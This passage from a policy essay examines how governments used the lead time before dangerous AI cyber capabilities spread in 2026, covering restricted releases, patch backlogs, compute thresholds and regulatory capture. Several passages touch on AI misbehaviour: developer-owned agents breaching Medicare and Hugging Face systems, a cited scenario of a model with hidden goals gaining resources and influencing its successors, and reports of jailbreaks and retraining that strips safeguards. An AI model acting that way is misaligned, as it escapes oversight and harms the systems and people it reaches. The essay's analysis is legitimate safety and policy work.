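Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory, so they depend on foreign companies and on the governments that oversee them. Britain has one of the best testing institutes, UK AISI, but even it can't be sure of access to new models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in the Indian Express, reports that UK AISI was testing the latest models in October 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. UK AISI had also written that no organisation outside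 the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The American government may have good security reasons to restrict a dangerous model. But each country that waits for access loses some of the time that the lead gives regulators, and it may have to prepare its hospitals and banks for a model it has never tested. The Medicare breach shows that a country can suffer an incident before it knows the model exists.

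The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. It could reduce the risk that one side mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. However, a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel will be of little use if developers take 12 weeks to report a breach.

### Harm before diffusion

The agents that entered the Medicare website and Hugging Face belonged to a frontier developer, and nobody had leaked, copied or published their models. These incidents raise an objection to the governance window argument itself, because its proponents mostly treat the time before diffusion as uneventful. The Medicare breach did minor damage, but a more capable system could do more.

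Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which internal systems could do much greater harm. A company might unknowingly use a model with hidden goals to do AI research, and the model could gain resources or influence its successors. Or a company whose models rapidly improved themselves could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions, without outsiders noticing. Both could happen without the capabilities spreading beyond the company, and a longer lead could make both worse by giving one company more time alone with the most capable systems. If so, measures that prolong the lead, such as chip controls, would reduce the risks that come from capabilities spreading but increase the risks inside the leading company.

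One reply to this objection is that regulators have few places to inspect when there are few developers. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord admitted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need only 36 people (author's arithmetic). Regulators would lose this advantage if the technology spread to more developers, so even if the lead is dangerous, it may be the best opportunity to catch this kind of danger. On this view, the objection is a reason to start inspections during training instead of shortly before release, and to apply safety standards to internal use.

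The reply is right about the number of companies, but each one has an enormous amount to inspect. OpenAI's search covered billions of training and evaluation runs and used about 7,000 graphics processors. Without similar tools, six visitors could examine only a small part of that. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI's employees missed warning signs for weeks despite having far more access than any outsider. An independent team with no product to finish might have noticed them.

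An evaluator who finds a danger still has to persuade someone to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings don't affect its decisions. At present, companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, and no American agency has a dedicated power to order a developer to pause a training run based on an evaluator's findings.

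## What was done with the time when dangerous cyber capabilities appeared in 2026?

Companies spent most of the time looking for software flaws and fixing some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest hacking models to selected users, who found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Standards made less progress, and Congress had passed none for such models by November 2026, when an open-weight model appeared to nearly match the first model Anthropic had restricted.

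### April to June: Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to program and reason, so other developers could expect to reach them without trying to build a hacking tool.

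UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next month, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

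Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the additions, estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, at a time when about 200 organisations had them.

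### August to October: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had originally put more emphasis on wide access. In an action plan published in April, it said advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay concentrated, and it wanted trusted people across society to have defensive tools.

OpenAI also applied Brockman's advice about the defenders' window to its own systems. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the company declared an internal emergency and assigned more than 250 people to find and fix weaknesses in over 100 service areas. This work took priority over everything except critical business operations. Few other organisations could do the same. In September, OpenAI started a programme for defenders with small staffs and budgets, such as water companies and local governments.

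The same month, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its own safety framework and limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group. Lehane wrote that the company also monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before more employees could use it.

Anthropic moved to a similar system on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its best models, with fewer blocked requests than ordinary customers face. Previously, Anthropic chose partners one by one. Both companies now sell a restricted product to the public and give vetted defenders broader access.

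### How long did the interval last?

Anthropic was the only company with such a model for a few weeks at most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, showed a comparable jump in UK AISI's tests. By May, a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber had also completed "The Last Ones" in its best attempt, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder. Rivals took longer to catch up at building exploits, and in July GPT-5.5 was still far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench.

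Open-weight models took longer still. In July, Kimi K3 did worse on "The Last Ones" than Mythos Preview had in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November and, by Moonshot's figures, nearly matched the July average of the leading American models on ExploitBench. If that is roughly Mythos Preview's level, open-weight models took 211 days, or about seven months, to reach it (author's arithmetic).

The window may have been longer, because Moonshot's score is unconfirmed and the public version is weaker at hacking. Glasswing partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

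The interval may have been much shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. Mozilla's results are evidence against his denial. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla did not run the two models on the same code, and it may have searched harder the second time.

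### How much did defenders repair?

The best public figures come from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and tell the software's maintainers, who then write a fix. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) and from the online dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

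| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports (author's arithmetic) | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that rate they would need almost four more years to deal with the reports already waiting, even if Anthropic sent no new ones (author's arithmetic).

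Some of those reports are wrong, though. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Skipping the outside check may get reports to maintainers sooner, but it leaves the checking to people who are already short of time.

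Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits can help people find flaws and write patches, but they don't pay anyone to review the patches.

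Companies with paid staff did better at fixing their own code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as Anthropic's open-source programme had recorded as fixed by November. For these companies, access to the best model seems to have mattered less than having employees who could approve and install fixes.

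Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, far less than a seven-month interval. That average can only include patched flaws, and at the time maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported. Mythos Preview's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the May update does not include the number repaired.

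Even the count of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, while the dashboard showed 629 on the same date (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck (2026) had found 202 in September, so the list showed only 15 more fixes after two months. The company also reports that more than 1,600 of the listed findings are duplicates.

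VulnCheck has traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But successful defence would produce the same low number, because nobody will exploit a flaw that defenders find and repair before criminals discover it. Nobody knows how many of the flaws criminals would otherwise have found.

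Once a fix is published, users also have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves less time to install the fix. GLM-5.3 has already produced working exploits from Firefox fixes. In October, American agencies told users to patch their systems or take them offline after OpenAI and outside researchers found a flaw in the programming language PHP that had existed since 2014, according to IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*. Government warnings can help because organisations that don't install the patch get no benefit from the discovery.

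Restricted release clearly made some repairs happen sooner. But defenders still had thousands of open reports at the start of November, so a large part of the time went into finding out how much work there was.

### The encryption announcements

A later discovery briefly looked like a second Mythos. On 30 November, after days of rumours that AI companies could break modern encryption, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

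Anthropic said the attack is faster than older methods only for keys much larger than any in use (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). Independent researchers told NPR that it would also need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own advisory on 2 December, urging operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

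The attack is not usable, so the announcements do not open another governance window. They do show the advantage of having a standard ready. The government could respond within two days because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already approved replacement methods, and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them immediately.

Installing the new encryption methods takes much longer. A White House order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. If a practical attack appeared, a seven-month lead would cover only a small part of that work. Upgrading also wouldn't protect data that spies had already stolen and stored to decrypt later.

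Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the American government before publication, much as it had shared Mythos Preview. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason to keep a result secret for so long when it had no immediate implications, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. The secrecy had let people imagine something much worse.

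### Did anyone set standards?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised to work with security organisations on recommendations for reporting flaws, updating software and protecting regulated industries. Its May update advised companies to release and install patches faster and to use established protections such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic acknowledged that the advice was not new. Following it would make organisations harder to attack, but it does not require anything of the next AI developer.

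Governments did more about the developers themselves, but most of these measures were voluntary or unfinished. The main exception was the June export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The dispute over that order shows how badly a standard was needed, since there was no agreed rule for how much a model's protections had to withstand. Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's protections against misuse. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make its protections perfect, so applying the same test to everyone would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for blocking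 unsafe releases, which could have supplied the missing rule.

In *After Mythos*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praises Anthropic's restraint but says it is not a governance scheme. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview, and little would compel the next developer to hold back a similar model. ARI mentions an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards required by OpenAI's own "high" cyber rating for the model. ARI wants independent experts to examine dangerous models before release. It also wants developers to submit a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It concedes that safety cases can't stop capabilities from spreading through research that bypasses the developer.

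There is a good case for voluntary restriction as an emergency measure. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that it sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). A developer knows about its model first and can restrict it the same day, without waiting for a law. It can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks and opened applications four months later, much faster than a legislature could have amended a list of approved users.

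OpenAI's treatment of Astra also suggests that restraint can spread without a law. Even Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it then published the model's parameters. But the defence is weak because each company decided for itself how much caution was enough. Voluntary restriction gained time to set a standard for this, but most of that time passed without one.

### Would this work for biology?

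Cybersecurity suits restricted release unusually well. Software has owners or maintainers who can write a repair once and send it to every user over the internet. The largest software companies also had the money and a strong commercial reason to join Glasswing. If defenders still fell thousands of reports behind, defenders in fields where repairs are slower would probably do worse.

Biological weaknesses are often harder to repair than software flaws, and some have no known remedy. If a model found a new way to make a virus more dangerous, trusted researchers could start work on a vaccine, but testing it, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it could easily take longer than seven months. Sharing the discovery would also be more dangerous, because a description of the virus could remain useful to attackers for years, while a description of a software flaw loses most of its value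 to them once everyone has installed the patch.

One case cannot show how often companies will restrict a dangerous model, or whether they would do so if their customers had less to gain from it. It also gives little reason to expect that a few months of early access would let defenders remove the weakness in biology. Protection there would depend much more on standards for developers and controls over laboratory materials, and in 2026 the extra time led to far less progress on standards than on repairs.

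## Which safeguards still work once a capability has spread?

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor or block people who run their own copies. Safeguards outside the model still work. A repaired security flaw, for example, stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. Premise 4 of the governance window argument, that standards still reduce harm after a capability has spread, therefore depends on which safeguards the standards require.

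| Safeguard | What it depends on | After the parameters are public |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring and account bans | The developer runs the model | They cover only the developer's own service |
| Refusals | Training that teaches the model to decline some requests | Anyone can retrain their copy to comply |
| Testing before release | A developer willing to delay or cancel the release | Results can warn defenders, but nobody can recall the model |
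| Removal of dangerous training data | Gaps in what the model has learned | Every copy has the gaps, but users can add the data back |
| Software repair | Maintainers who write fixes and users who install them | It works against any model |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Suppliers that check orders for DNA | It works whichever model the buyer consulted |
| Incident response | Prepared organisations | It still works, but investigators lack the developer's records |

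### While the developer runs the model

A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, shut a criminal's account and improve its filters after someone gets around them, which happens often. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers could break safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the nonprofit Far.ai later discovered hundreds of them when it examined Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and Grok 4.5, from xAI. Developers of closed models can block a jailbreak once they know about it, but someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have to install the fix.

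The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

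This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publication, since Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but also noted that people who run the model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can add their own safeguards. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. It is useful to honest businesses, but criminals will leave it out. Hosting companies still matter because the largest models need expensive hardware, so many people will use a host instead of running their own copy. According to Metro Libre, Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year by offering the model as a service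 to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use such agreements to require monitoring, and governments could impose the same requirement on hosts directly.

### Before publication

Testing can prevent harm only if the developer does it before publishing and is prepared to act on the results. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim criticised DeepSeek for publishing its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. He thought the model was probably not dangerous and that DeepSeek might have tested it privately, but he cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though its distributors eventually withdrew it.

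The FRONTIER Act would require some developers to report on the risks of a substantially modified model before or when they release it. The bill lists publishing a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification, so these developers would have to look at the risks again before publishing the parameters, but they could still publish them.

A short delay can also help. Z.ai used its two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company then published the model under a permissive licence.

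Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. The company removed material about hacking from the model's training text and vulnerability research from its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

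By Moonshot's figures, the removal had a modest effect, lowering the model's score on the company's internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled the share of problems the model failed to solve (author's arithmetic), but the published version still outperformed its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank but points out that it comes from a launch post, not a technical report. Outsiders can test the published model, but they can't check how much the removal weakened it unless Moonshot also gives them the unrestricted one.

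The effect may have been modest because hacking skill comes partly from general programming ability, as Anthropic believed it did in Mythos Preview. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro allows users to retrain it, and a criminal who added hacking data might recover some of the lost ability. Others could choose a different model, such as the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same internal test in Moonshot's own results, reproduced by IT之家.

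Moonshot's aim would also let it publish a model that only equals the best closed model, because such a model doesn't extend the frontier. Publishing it would give everyone a capability that had been limited to a few vetted users. To preserve the governance window, Moonshot would have to hold back abilities that closed models already have but open-weight models lack.

### Outside the model

Software repair, gene-synthesis screening and incident response don't require anyone to control the AI model, but they face practical difficulties. In 2026, for example, maintainers could not fix software flaws nearly as fast as Anthropic's partners and researchers found them.

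Gene-synthesis screening is meant to stop people from buying the DNA for a dangerous virus or toxin. The supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This safeguard can still work after the AI capability has spread, because even someone with perfect instructions from a model needs the DNA.

Screening DNA orders works well only if nearly every supplier does it, because a buyer turned away by one can try another. Buyers might also split an order into harmless-looking pieces or make the DNA themselves. California's AB 1864 addresses the last problem by covering machines that make DNA as well as the genes, but a state law has little power over foreign suppliers that don't sell in California. An AI design tool might also propose a sequence that does the same harm without resembling anything on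 the supplier's list of dangerous sequences, so suppliers have to keep improving their checks as AI improves.

Incident response includes disconnecting infected computers, restoring data from backups and, in an epidemic, tracing and treating the people exposed. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, but if the model is closed, the developer can also search its own records and shut down the attacker's access. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI could review what its agents had done. A criminal who runs a private copy of a model won't share the records with investigators.

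Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

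### Why compute thresholds erode

A law that sets standards for frontier developers has to define who they are. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that recent state laws use the same number. The threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, and as training gets more efficient, a given capability needs less of it.

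Suppose that in January 2027 a developer trains a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. It is the first model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If the compute needed for this ability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs 10^27 / g^t operations after t years. This reaches the threshold when g^t = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

The table uses three of the published estimates of g (author's arithmetic).

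| Yearly fall in compute (g) | Operations needed in January 2028 | Operations needed in January 2029 | Falls below 10^26 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | February 2029 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | April 2028 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | July 2027 |

After the date in the last column, a new company could train a model with the same ability and have no obligations under the Act. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have a year to publish their first safety frameworks. In the 60-fold case, a model with the dangerous ability would fall below the threshold more than five months before that deadline.

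If the compute needed for a capability starts closer to the threshold, a single generation of models can bring it below. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The same improvement would reduce a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold (author's arithmetic). Distillation could reduce the counted compute further, since the bill's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the model whose outputs a developer copies.

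The bill's text, published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when setting the threshold, but would only allow the official to raise it. The official therefore couldn't lower the threshold even after concluding that those improvements had made it too high.

A fixed compute threshold would still cover the newest models from developers whose training runs keep growing. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders helps to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". But the threshold won't cover smaller developers that later reach the same capability with less compute.

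The Act's definition of catastrophic risk could also narrow as capabilities spread. It covers a model's help with a biological or cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". Once an open-weight model offers the same help, a developer could argue that its own model adds no such risk. The drafters partly anticipated this. A separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court might have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

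#### Capability and company size

A capability threshold would apply to any model that passed a particular test, such as completing a simulated attack on a network, so it wouldn't weaken as training became cheaper. But somebody has to test each model, after at least some training, to find out whether the rule applies. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and developers who want to avoid the rule have a reason not to try hard. Testing every small model for dangerous abilities would also be expensive.

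Company size is much easier to check. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For the heaviest duties, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praised these spending tests for sparing startups.

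But these limits apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A rich company with a dangerous model trained below 10^26 operations would escape them. A limit based only on company size would cover that company but miss a small firm that reached the same capability cheaply. If the small firm published its model, the capability would spread as widely as if a large company had published it.

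A law could require testing by developers above a compute or spending threshold, then use the results to decide what those developers must do next. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring large developers to set their own capability thresholds. To cover followers too, it would need a lower compute threshold or a power to require tests of smaller models that seem dangerous. The rules would also have to cover open-weight models, which the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not yet cover.

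### Adapt to the spread or try to stop it?

Toner wants societies to use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare. She considers trying to stop the spread unrealistic, and the table shows why. If g is 6, then by January 2031 a government that wanted to stop the capability in the example from spreading to anyone would have to police training runs less than a thousandth the size of the original (author's arithmetic), and it would have to watch far more people each year.

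Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against ransomware, for example, criminal penalties might deter an attacker, software fixes might stop the attack, and offline backups would help a hospital recover. If one measure fails, the others may still limit the damage.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience to nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on a few companies' safeguards, which become single points of failure. They want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

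Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare dangerous AI capabilities to weapons of mass destruction and want governments to keep these capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model parameters from theft and building safeguards into AI systems. They reject the argument that wide access will help defenders enough to offset the danger, because they think attackers have a structural advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure.

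The dispute therefore depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easily defenders can stop an attack when both sides have similar technology. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military scenarios which found that this balance varies widely and that missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker. They expect similar variation among AI capabilities. The balance matters most when performance on a task nears its ceiling, because defenders can then no longer rely on having a better model.

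#### Software

Adaptation is feasible for most software because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. UK AISI recommends using access to the best closed models to act before the same capabilities become available without those models' safeguards. Toner proposes essentially the same thing.

The events of 2026 also support part of the case for nonproliferation. Defenders had about seven months to work with Mythos-level models partly because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted theirs. But the restrictions did not stop an open-weight model from nearly matching those models by November, so a policy based on restrictions alone would have failed.

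Critical infrastructure is harder to protect because many hospitals and power companies use old equipment that they can't quickly replace or shut down. For them, the resilience Narayanan and Kapoor advocate might mean separating important machines from the internet and practising working without computers. If these measures take years, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a good argument for delaying the spread of the most dangerous hacking abilities. China's draft export controls take a similar approach. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express.

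Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes a compromise between unrestricted publication and a ban. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The money would encourage research into removing dangerous abilities and building guardrails that users can't easily strip out. Businesses might switch to these models if they were good enough. Criminals could still choose the least protected model, so the plan would work best before a dangerous capability appears in any open-weight model.

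#### Biology

Attackers probably have the advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Governments could use an adaptation buffer to extend DNA screening and improve outbreak detection, but they could not vaccinate people against a virus nobody had identified. Each extra month of delay is worth far more when a single failure could kill millions than it is for ordinary software flaws, and this favours nonproliferation.

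Controls on compute would work for only some biological dangers. They can delay large general-purpose models that might coach an untrained person to cause biological harm, but they can do little about specialised models like AlphaFold. Training AlphaFold took about a millionth of the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold (author's arithmetic), and the Act would not cover such models in any case because it applies only to general-purpose ones. Governments would instead have to restrict the most dangerous biological data or the materials needed to use a model's designs.

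Supporters of either approach can therefore accept gene-synthesis screening. It limits the spread of dangerous materials, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would want, and it works after the AI capability has spread, as Toner and Bernardi would want. The two sides would still disagree about whether to let developers publish a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The case for withholding such a model's parameters is much stronger than in most of cybersecurity, because publication is irreversible and screening will sometimes fail.

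Removing training data may also work better in biology than it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a general assistant can do most of its work without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Developers may not have long to try it, because open-weight models are close behind closed ones in biology. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind, and in Moonshot's results three open-weight models come within 2.3 percentage points of the best closed model on the BioMysteryBench benchmark. Neither result shows that these models could help someone make a weapon.

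## Does concentration help regulators, or help the largest developers shape the rules?

When developers withhold a dangerous model, the capability stays with a few companies. This makes the regulator's job easier, but it also gives those companies more say over the rules and more power if the rules fail.

### Why a few large developers are easier to regulate

A regulator has only a handful of frontier developers to inspect, and perhaps only two of them lead the rest. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

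Large developers can also afford to comply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A startup with 20 employees could do very little of this.

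Frontier training also needs large data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on chips, electricity and investors. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this makes AI much easier for a state to control than encryption was (*Locked Down*). But inspectors still have to get inside the data centres. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

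Agreement is also easier among a handful of companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 74% chance that all six signatories of the White House accord kept it. With 60 companies, the chance would be 5% (author's arithmetic). In practice, companies watch each other, so one defection could lead to several more.

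### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. AI developers are well placed to capture their regulators because they know more about their models than the officials who write the rules.

Capture can take the form of strict rules. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the economic idea of raising rivals' costs to Amodei's plan. Anthropic volunteers to admit outside evaluators, then asks governments to make its competitors do the same. Such a law would give Anthropic an advantage over companies less prepared to comply. Il Foglio compares this to Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday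 alcohol sales and the Baptists who supported them on moral grounds, and argues that Anthropic plays both roles. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly predicts that heavy regulation will destroy new companies that lack the incumbents' money.

Capture can also produce weak rules, or none. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation and about rules that favoured some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 interviews. A company may avoid debate about some dangers by persuading lawmakers to discuss a different one.

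OpenAI's change of position fits either kind. In August 2024, Jason Kwon wrote to Senator Wiener for the company, opposing SB 1047 and arguing that such rules should be federal. By September 2026, OpenAI supported several state laws and had endorsed four more California bills, including some it had not backed before. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. That is a good reason to change position, but the endorsements also risked little because the legislature had already passed all four bills.

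Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to startups. If OpenAI mainly wanted to burden small rivals, it probably wouldn't ask Congress to exempt them, but the exemption may protect startups less than it seems to. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in some bills spare them higher compliance costs. A startup would also lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

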